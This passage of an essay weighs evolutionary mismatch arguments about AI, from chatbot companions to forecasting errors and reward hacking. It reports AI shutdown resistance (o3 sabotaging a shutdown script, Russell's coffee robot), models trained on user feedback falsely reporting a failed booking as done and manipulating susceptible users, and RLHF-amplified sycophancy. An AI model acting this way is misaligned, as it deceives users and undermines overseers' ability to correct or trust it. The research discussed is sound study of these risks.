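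A larger experiment could separate the four explanations. Participants would use a chatbot for three months, and researchers would randomly assign its warmth, making some versions as warm as messages from close friends and others much warmer. They would also randomize whether the chatbot used manipulative farewells, whether it prompted people at the same time every day, and whether participants joined a weekly social group. Now and then, participants would choose between talking to the chatbot and talking to a friendly person, knowing which was which.

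If AI companions are supernormal stimuli, people should choose the versions warmer than a friend most often, even when they have joined the social group and their chatbot uses no prompts or tricks. If loneliness matters most, joining the group should reduce use at every level of warmth. If use is a habit, people should continue when researchers later make the chatbot colder. If product design is the main cause, people should leave much sooner when the chatbot doesn't try to keep them.

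Even if people clearly preferred the warmest versions, that wouldn't show that the preference had evolved, because they may have learned to value warmth from their families and friends. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment in places where friends express affection very differently. The most appealing level of warmth should follow local custom if the preference is learned, and vary less if it evolved. Kirk and colleagues' participants all lived in Britain, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

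## The claim that people cannot perceive AI risk because of how they evolved

Some writers apply the mismatch argument to the people judging AI risk, whether or not those people have ever used a chatbot. They argue that human brains evolved to notice snakes and angry faces, so people miss dangers that are gradual, abstract or exponential, and that the dangers of AI are of this kind.

Mike Brooks (2026) makes a strong version of this claim in *Our Evolutionary Blindness to the AI Revolution*, a column for Psychology Today. He writes that people can't comprehend what is happening "because we didn't evolve to see it", and quotes Wilson's line about Paleolithic emotions. His example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where 1.5 million of them had gathered that week to post, debate and invent a religion. He says most people had no idea because they "literally cannot see it".

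A simpler explanation is that the gathering was a week old and most people hadn't heard of it. It was also less strange than it sounded, because an investigation found that about 17,000 humans controlled the agents, an average of 88 each. Brooks has the same kind of brain as everyone else and noticed Moltbook, so the claim can't be that people are unable to see such things. Seeing them may still take information most people don't have or effort they don't make, but people can get the information and make the effort.

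### Gilbert on climate change

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a more careful version of the argument, about global warming, in a Los Angeles Times essay reprinted on his blog as *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). An editor had asked him why people who quit smoking and save for retirement weren't more alarmed about the climate. Gilbert answered that the brain evolved to respond to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, immediate and sudden, and that terrorism has all four features while global warming has none.

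To support the first feature, he compares anthrax with influenza. Anthrax kills almost nobody in a typical year but worries people because someone has to send it, while influenza kills hundreds of thousands. For the last, he imagines a refrigerator whose hum rises in pitch over several weeks without anyone noticing. The refrigerator illustrates well how the senses adapt, but people learn about the climate mostly from graphs and news reports, which can show fifty years of change on one page.

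The Montreal Protocol is also a counterexample. Gilbert remarks that no society has a moral rule about atmospheric chemistry, but in this 1987 treaty governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though the damage was unintended, gradual, invisible and mostly in the future. Manufacturers could replace those chemicals far more easily than anyone can replace fossil fuels, which probably explains more of the difference between the responses to ozone depletion and climate change than the human brain does.

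Gilbert was not writing about AI, and his four features don't obviously support Brooks's conclusion, because AI has examples of each. Fraudsters use AI on purpose, fake nudes of schoolchildren offend almost everyone, some people fear for their jobs this year, and companies release new models on a particular day. Many films also have AI villains. By Gilbert's reasoning, people should find it easier to worry about AI than about the climate. This is another case where evolutionary reasoning can be used to predict either of two opposite reactions.

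### Yudkowsky on biases

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) offered people who worry about human extinction a different explanation of why others don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first writers to warn at length about advanced AI, but his chapter hardly uses evolution. It mentions the ancestral environment in passing, to suggest that films like *The Terminator* can influence people's forecasts because our ancestors could trust whatever they saw. The rest of the chapter relies on experiments and surveys.

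Some of these suggest that people will worry too little. Studies of flood plains found that people tend to treat the largest flood in recent experience as the largest they need to plan for, and turn down insurance even when heavily subsidised. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so people may underestimate its chance in the same way. In one experiment, smoke came into a room under the door. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it, but only 10% did when two others, who were working for the researchers, ignored it. People may likewise take one another's calm about AI as a sign there is nothing to fear.

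Other biases could make people worry too much. Business students about to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, which included that flight. Yudkowsky argues that adding details makes a story feel more likely, even though each one makes it less likely because it is one more thing that has to be true. This applies equally to detailed accounts of how an AI takes over the world and of why it won't.

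We can't determine from the experiments which of these biases has more influence when people think about AI. For that we need to look at what people believe. If evolution left people unable to perceive AI risk, we would expect them not to worry about AI and to underestimate how fast it is changing.

### Whether people worry

Many Americans do worry about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a survey research centre, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples and finds more negative than positive views in each. It also cites a Quinnipiac University poll that asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". About 35%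 were somewhat concerned and 38% very concerned.

A person can be somewhat concerned about a possibility without expecting it to happen, so the total of 73% probably overstates the alarm. But if people couldn't perceive the danger, it is hard to see why so many would choose "very". Concern has also grown quickly. In 2021, the Pew Research Center found that people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one.

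A defender could instead make a weaker prediction, that people will say they are worried but won't treat the danger as urgent. This is closer to what puzzled Gilbert's editor, and it fits the survey evidence better. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Even among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not put AI in their top two.

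That gap is striking, but voters could name only two issues, and most have immediate expenses such as rent to worry about. Some may also doubt that any politician could do much about AI, or may have said "likely" without thinking hard about it. To test Gilbert's explanation, a pollster could find people who think a catastrophe from AI and an attack by a hostile country are equally likely, and ask which they want the government to deal with first. If they mostly chose the attack, and thought the government equally able to prevent either, that would lend his explanation some support.

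Some evidence supports his point about human villains. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Brian O'Neill as saying that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. But people have heard of AI-assisted fraud and have not yet seen an AI try to wipe anyone out, so they would have reason to rank the two this way even if they reacted to all threats alike.

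Politics seems to matter more than any of this. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI ending humanity. About three years later, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Liberals and conservatives have the same evolutionary past, so something else must have separated them.

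### Whether people underestimate the pace

The prediction about pace has done much better. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. (They had at least noticed.) Forecasters who put numbers on their expectations made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own:

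| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
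| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, and the general public were the furthest off. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. AI experts were closer than the superforecasters and the public, but even they could be far off. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those in September 2026, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

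Experiments have shown that people find rapid growth hard to extrapolate. A quantity that starts at 3 and triples every year passes 59,000 in nine years, and hardly anyone guesses a number that large. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found that when people extended growing series by intuition, it was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

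Later experiments were more encouraging. Joris Lammers and colleagues found in March 2020 that Americans assumed coronavirus cases grew linearly, but that warning them about this mistake raised their estimates. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people underestimated an epidemic less when they were told how long cases took to double than when they were told the daily growth rate. If presenting the same facts differently helps people, at least part of their difficulty is with the arithmetic.

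Todd describes a similar mistake. He hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a test score may take as long to rise from 2% to 4% as it later takes to rise from 10% to 20%. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, someone who adds two points per period will expect 12% four periods later, while someone who doubles it each period will expect 64%. But Todd also gives a reason for his low forecasts that doesn't involve misjudging curves. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new. This was a sensible hedge, but it turned out to be wrong. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

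The forecasts in the table are also less independent than they look. One burst of progress raised most of the scores at once, so everyone who expected the slower trend to continue guessed too low on several measures. Forecasters also didn't underestimate everything, since most of them correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue in 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high.

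### What evolution adds to the forecasting error

An evolved weakness that everyone shares could explain why people tend to underestimate, but it can't by itself explain why experts underestimated by less than the public did. That requires a difference between the groups. One possible explanation is that experts knew more about what companies were building. Another is that they may have entered the field because they already expected a lot from AI, in which case their guesses would have looked good in any period of fast progress.

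A defender could say that everyone starts with the same bias and experts learn to correct it, as pilots learn to trust their instruments over their sense of balance. This is quite possible, but a defender who says it concedes that people can learn to see the danger. It also doesn't explain why the superforecasters, who have more practice than almost anyone at correcting for bias, did about as badly as the public. Good forecasters often assume that things will keep changing at roughly their usual rate. This works well for elections and wars, but it seems likely to have failed them here.

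People have also overestimated how soon AI would arrive. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Yudkowsky says he once gave a 90% chance of AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, but by 2008 he considered the number "complete gibberish" because he had no basis for such precision. Human brains were the same in 1965 as in 2025, so a theory that explains only the forecasts that were too low fails to explain a good part of the forecasting record.

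### Pinker and the alpha male

People who dismiss fears about AI also appeal to evolution. Steven Pinker, a psychologist and prominent defender of evolutionary psychology, wrote in a 2015 essay for the website Edge that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He developed the point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal and doesn't determine what the goal is. In his view, humans combine intelligence with a desire to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive, but engineers design AI, so there is no reason for it to want power unless someone builds that in.

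Pinker is right to distinguish intelligence from goals, and the distinction is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever machine must be ambitious. But the main arguments for worrying about AI don't assume that. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Pinker with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, though nobody gave it a wish to survive. A capable machine might likewise seek money, computing power and freedom from interference, because they are useful for almost any goal.

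Pinker answers this kind of example by arguing that a machine clever enough to outwit people would also be clever enough to understand that coffee wasn't all they cared about. It probably would, but Pinker himself distinguishes knowing something from wanting it, so a machine could understand what people meant and still pursue the goal its training had given it. The real disagreement is about whether training produces machines that care about what people meant, which has little to do with human dominance hierarchies.

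Researchers can investigate that by testing machines. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model, while solving maths problems, sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Training may simply have rewarded the model for finishing tasks. That would be enough for Russell's argument, which doesn't depend on machines having a drive for dominance. However, interfering with a script in a test is far less serious than a takeover.

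Pinker's psychological claim may still be partly right. People readily attribute minds to machines, and film-makers like robots that behave like conquerors. A crude test would be whether men, or people who score high on measures of dominance, fear AI more than others do. Pew's surveys have generally found American women more wary of AI than men, which doesn't fit the claim well, though Pinker was writing about the people who invent the scenarios, not the public.

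### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Brooks's explanation of why people are calm and Pinker's explanation of why they are afraid could both be correct without settling whether AI is dangerous. Judging a belief true or false by where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A critic might correctly call it a symptom of the novelist's inability to cope with modern life, but finding the yearly probability of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy. Yudkowsky makes the same reply to a writer who thought that gradual progress in AI was a more mature idea than a sudden leap: "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve."

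The origin of a belief is sometimes relevant, however. In 2011 the philosopher Guy Kahane set out the usual form of an evolutionary debunking argument. The first premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The second is that the process doesn't track the truth, meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. The argument concludes that the belief is unjustified, which is weaker than saying it is false, and this follows only if the person has no better reason to hold it.

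Suppose a man thinks AI is safe only because it doesn't feel threatening. If he learns that feelings of threat don't respond to slow or unfamiliar dangers, he should stop treating his calm as evidence, but he hasn't learned that AI is dangerous. Similarly, a woman who fears AI only because clever creatures seem bound to want power should give up that reason once she accepts Pinker's point, but she hasn't learned that AI is safe. If she had also read Russell's argument, she would still have to find a mistake in it before dismissing it.

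Both psychological explanations could be true of the same person, who might overlook slow changes and also see rivals where there are none. To find out how much danger there is, that person would need to know what goals AI systems acquire in training, how well developers can detect bad goals, and how much the systems are allowed to do without anyone checking.

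## How far a mismatch argument should move an estimate

A mismatch argument is evidence about how people will respond to AI. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a rough idea of how far that evidence should move an estimate. The calculation needs a starting estimate and a likelihood ratio, which was used earlier to measure how much a fluent answer reveals about a speaker's knowledge. The numbers below are illustrative, and trying others shows how much the results depend on them.

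### A story and a successful prediction

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a new medium will do large-scale harm. She then reads a persuasive essay arguing that human minds did not evolve to cope with it. How much the essay should change her estimate depends on how likely someone was to make this argument if the medium will do harm, and how likely if it won't. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Her 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 1.125 gives odds of about 0.28, or a probability of 22%.

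The result depends heavily on the 0.8. That number is high because every recent invention was absent from the ancestral environment, so a writer can always start a mismatch story from that fact. If she thought writers told such stories about only 30% of harmless media, the ratio would be 3 and her estimate would rise to 43%. But to defend the 30%, she would have to name many harmless media for which nobody could think of a mismatch story.

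She would learn more if nobody managed to think of a story, because the ratio would then be 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5, and her estimate should fall to 11%. She also shouldn't count the same story again each time she reads it, because once one writer has had the idea, others will repeat it whether or not the medium is dangerous. Multiplying by 1.125 for each of ten essays would wrongly raise her estimate to 45%.

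A prediction that could easily have failed is worth much more. Suppose a researcher predicts that people with plenty of friends will still prefer a chatbot that is warmer than any friend, and an experiment then finds this. If the result had a probability of 0.6 given that chatbots will do large-scale harm and 0.1 given that they won't, the ratio is 6 and her estimate rises from 20% to 60%. If the experiment finds no such preference, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9 and her estimate falls to 10%. The gap between 22% and 60% is a numerical version of Machery's distinction between finding a hypothesis and confirming it. (The ratio of 6 measures support for harm, not for evolution. If the researcher had got the idea from a marketing textbook, the result should raise her estimate just as much.)

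She also needs to be clear about which harm she is estimating. Users' loneliness is weak evidence about whether an AI system will acquire dangerous goals. Suppose a man puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and half of that comes from scenarios in which AI systems mislead their overseers. Applying a ratio of 1.125 to that half raises it from 5% to 5.6%, and his total to 10.6%.

### Once someone has measured the response

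Knowing where a response came from helps most when nobody has measured the response itself. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and, while running, gives a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%. Knowing this screens off the time of day, meaning that learning it is also night shouldn't change the estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

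Human evolution likewise affects chatbot users through the responses they have now. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks hardly changed its users' opinions. Learning that people evolved to trust familiar companions is no reason to revise that result upwards. In open debate, AI moved people by 13 points, and learning that trust in detailed arguments is only a habit is no reason to lower that figure.

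Screening off is rarely complete. LessWrong's page on *screening off* warns that it may not apply if the first fact is connected to the outcome by another path, and there may well be one here. An evolved response could be harder to unlearn than an acquired habit, so two responses that are equally strong today could do different amounts of harm over ten years. Measurements are also imprecise, so if a small trial is compatible with anything from no effect to a large one, a good reason to expect a large effect should still raise the estimate somewhat.

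### Longer use, stronger systems and other people

No experiment has followed people through ten years with an AI companion, or tested a model that nobody has built yet. The origin of a response might help us guess what will happen in such cases, but medical researchers have learned to be careful with this kind of reasoning. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, warn that researchers often understand mechanisms incompletely, that what they learn in a laboratory may not apply outside it, and that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die.

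*Models and mechanisms*, a paper about applying animal experiments to humans, proposes a method called comparative process tracing. Roughly, researchers trace the steps of a process in the case they have studied, then check the new case at the steps where it is most likely to differ. This lets them extrapolate without already knowing everything about the new case.

The taste for sugar does fairly well on such a check. Newborns prefer sweet liquids before they have had much chance to learn the preference, so we can expect people who have never seen a soft drink to like one. We can be less certain that they will become obese, because that also depends on the price of the drinks and what else people eat. Extrapolating from evolution is sound when there is independent evidence that the response evolved, as there is with newborns, and when the response leads to the harm through the same steps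 in the new case. Evolution adds to the argument only if it also leads us to expect something that a learned habit would not.

Using what we know about attachment to predict how people will respond to AI companions is harder. Babies become attached to the people who look after them, which is good evidence that attachment evolved. But in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people became more attached to warm chatbots while enjoying them less, and research on babies doesn't indicate what adults would do after a year of using them.

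A measured trend is a better guide to stronger systems than an analogy with evolution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that models become about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. If that trend continued, training a model with 100 times as much computing power would make it about 3.6 points more persuasive. The report also notes that evidence about the size of future effects is limited.

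The best way to find out how an untested group responds is to test it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. If researchers find a similarly strong response in three countries this different, they have some reason to expect it in a fourth, whether people inherited it or learned it from similar schools and media. Even an inherited response may not harm everyone who has it: food advertising made children eat more but had no clear effect on adults.

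### How often earlier warnings came true

The obvious source for the starting estimate of 20% is the record of earlier warnings. Some psychologists find that record reassuring. *Avoiding Irrelevance* argues that early concerns about a technology repeatedly prove "overinflated and then inaccurate" as most people take it up.

Six of the warnings described earlier had more mixed results. The warning about online gambling came true for a minority of users, and the one about television and social life was partly right. The warnings about subliminal advertising, loneliness on the early internet and deepfakes in the 2024 elections mostly failed, and researchers still disagree about social media and adolescents. A strict scorer might count one success in six, or 17%, and a generous one three in six, or 50%.

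Six cases are too few to support either figure. Even in a random sample, one success in six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%. This sample isn't random, because people pick out memorable cases in hindsight. Most of the six were also general alarms rather than mismatch arguments.

Warnings about health and the environment seem to have a very different record. Hansen and Tickner studied them in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency. According to Dialogue Earth, they examined 88 cases that critics had labelled unfounded scares, hoaxes or myths, and found only four false alarms. About a third of the cases showed evidence of a real risk, and another third were unresolved. Even among these dismissed warnings, the share of real risks could therefore be anywhere from about a third to 95%.

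That result is disputed too. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier publication of the 88 cases because its criteria counted highly uncertain risks as real even when nobody had shown any harm. People will start with a low estimate if they compare AI with comic books and a high one if they compare it with asbestos. That choice matters far more than the mismatch story, which, with a ratio of 1.125, raises an estimate of 10% to 11% and one of 40% to 43%.

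### Whether AI is a different case

Critics of the base-rate argument say AI differs from radio and television in ways that make the old record a poor guide. In *Counterfeit people are here to replace you*, an essay about AI companions for the magazine Aporia, Winegard responds to the objection that nearly every generation has denounced new technology by arguing that this time the evolutionary mismatch is greater and the change is faster.

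Winegard argues that chatbots are a greater mismatch than pets, because pets usually add to human company, whereas a chatbot seems human enough to replace it. This difference may matter, but nobody has a scale for measuring degrees of mismatch, and people have made similar claims about earlier technologies. Orben quotes the director of the Child Study Association of America, who argued in 1935 that radio was worse than earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out".

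Earlier media also spread quickly. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 17 million in 1932. ChatGPT spread faster, reaching about 800 million weekly users in under three years, but human genes could not have adapted to either that quickly. The faster spread matters because it gives people and institutions less time to learn.

Two-way conversation is a more important difference, because a television can't answer a viewer's objections. In the persuasion experiments, though, conversation was only about 50% more persuasive than reading one short message. That gap might grow over months of use, since a chatbot can also remember what a user has said.

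The best reason to expect AI to differ from past cases is that companies train models on human approval. Broadcasters also tried to please their audiences, but they had to choose among programmes that people had made. Training repeatedly changes the model itself towards whatever earns a high score.

### Exploiting judges that never evolved

The argument about training doesn't need a premise about evolution. A judge who notices only part of what matters will sometimes give a bad answer a high score, and a search for high scores can find those answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

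*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a judge scores three possible answers to one question. The score partly measures true quality and partly measures something irrelevant, such as polish.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

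The score correctly ranks A above B, and the model nearly always gives one of those answers, but the score ranks C, the worst answer, highest. Suppose the model writes several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. With four drafts, the average quality of its answers rises from 0.74 to 0.84, because it usually produces A at least once and seldom produces C. With ten drafts, the average is 0.81. With a hundred, it falls to 0.47, because there is an 87% chance that at least one draft is C.

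A little optimisation therefore helps in this case, but a lot does harm. Other judges may remain reliable under more optimisation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that more optimisation remains useful if extreme scores come mostly from exceptionally good answers, but becomes useless or harmful if they come mostly from exceptionally large errors by the judge. Enough optimisation can therefore exploit any limited judge whose errors are large enough, but not every judge who makes mistakes.

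Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove more generally that when a judge measures only some dimensions of quality, a system with limited effort that responds to the judge will neglect the others. This holds whether the judge is a person, another model or a fixed set of rules.

Their proof compares the system with an ideal one, not an untrained one, so training could still improve the system. The size of the loss also depends on how strongly the judge's reward influences the system. In a simple example, two qualities matter equally but the judge measures only one, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the judge's reward and the real goal have equal weight, the system puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality, but the total value is only about 5% below the best possible. If the judge's reward has nine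 times the weight of the real goal, the loss is 23%.

Models have also learned to exploit artificial judges in experiments. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on the approval of users simulated by language models. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users gave poor ratings when told about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In a therapy task, the model learned to identify and manipulate susceptible users, even when they made up only 2% of the total, while behaving normally with the rest.

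The simulated users had no evolutionary history. They may have picked up some human weaknesses from the human writing they learned from, but the lie about the booking would work on anyone who couldn't check the tool. The researchers deliberately made the feedback exploitable, so the experiment is evidence about what training does with such users, not about how common they are. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar failure with an automated score. A legal model trained on surface features learned to write longer answers with more citations and jargon, but without committing to a conclusion.

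The best-known experiment with human judges is weaker evidence than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories, using scores from a second model that had learned human preferences. People with three minutes to check its answers accepted 47% of the wrong ones before training and 70% afterwards.

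But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that in 86–88% of the examples the model had seen too little of the story to work out the answer. The scoring model had not seen the story at all. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained higher scores at the expense of accuracy. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the study with people. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll had helped lead the experiments with simulated users.

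Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimisation can amplify a judge's bias but doesn't create one. They had publicly available scoring models rate answers to questions in which the user suggested something false. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Human raters may favour agreement because it feels kind, but they may also share the user's mistake, which could happen to a judge with any evolutionary past.

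Someone who finds this argument convincing has a reason to put the risk from AI above the base rate for older media. But she shouldn't raise her estimate again because of a mismatch story about the same flattery, because her estimate already accounts for judges having weaknesses. Evolutionary reasoning may still help her guess which weaknesses to look for.

### Weak evidence and high stakes

People who favour precaution can accept all this and still argue that society should act before the evidence is strong if the harm could be enormous. The size of a possible harm does justify spending more on prevention, but it doesn't make the harm more probable, just as a house's high price is a reason to insure it for more but doesn't make it more likely to burn down.

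Suppose the harm from a new medium would cost £10 billion, and a safety measure would halve the chance of it. If a mismatch argument raises the estimated chance of harm from 20% to 22%, the value of the measure rises from £1 billion to £1.1 billion. The argument changes the decision only if the measure costs between £1 billion and £1.1 billion.

If the prediction succeeded and raised the estimate to 60%, the measure would be worth £3 billion, twice the higher price of £1.5 billion. On the earlier numbers, the prediction has a 20% chance of succeeding, so testing it before deciding on the measure would be worth up to £300 million, as long as waiting did no harm.

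But waiting often does harm. The University of Cambridge describes a 2025 article in *Science* in which Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue that companies use the slow pace of research to resist regulation. They propose "minimum viable evidence", a threshold for starting to test safety measures. The threshold would be lower for a company that obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret.

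This proposal allows people to act early without pretending to know more than they do. A plausible mismatch argument might justify a trial in which some users get a chatbot that doesn't try to stop them from leaving, but it wouldn't justify believing that chatbots are ruining people's friendships.

Other supporters of precaution have blurred this distinction. Orben quotes a 1989 editorial in *Pediatrics* that warned professionals against using a lack of validated research as a reason for "minimizing the importance of television's effect" on children's behaviour. Professionals may have had good reason to advise parents to limit television without that research, but a lack of research is no reason to think the effect is large.

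Acting can also do harm. A ban on AI companions would take them away from people who say a companion stopped them from thinking about suicide. Trials and small design changes are easier to justify on weak evidence because companies can reverse them if they turn out badly.

### A checklist for new mismatch arguments

The table applies six questions to Winegard's essay about AI companions.

| Question | Winegard's argument |
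|---|---|
| Which trait is failing, and what cue triggers it? | The desire for company, which chatbots trigger with constant patience and agreement |
| What result would show that the argument is wrong? | He doesn't give one. He expects chatbots to replace human relationships, but gives no number or date |
| Would people tell this story about a harmless technology? | Probably, since it could apply to almost anything people enjoy alone |
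| Has anyone measured the response directly? | Yes, in trials of up to about a month, which found no overall harm to social health |
| What does evolution add to the measurements? | A reason to study years of heavy use, which the trials didn't cover |
| What would it cost to act, and could people undo it? | Removing manipulative farewells would be cheap and reversible, while a ban could hurt people who benefit |

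The essay by itself probably deserves a ratio only a little above 1. But researchers could turn one of Winegard's claims into a risky prediction. He suggests that a quarrel that might once have ended in reconciliation may now end a relationship, because a chatbot is such an easy alternative. Researchers could recruit couples, give both partners in a random half of the couples free access to an AI companion for a year, and record how long all the couples took to make up after arguments and how many separated. If the couples with companions made up just as quickly and separated no more often, that would count against his claim. If they did clearly worse, that should move a careful reader's estimate much further than the essay does.
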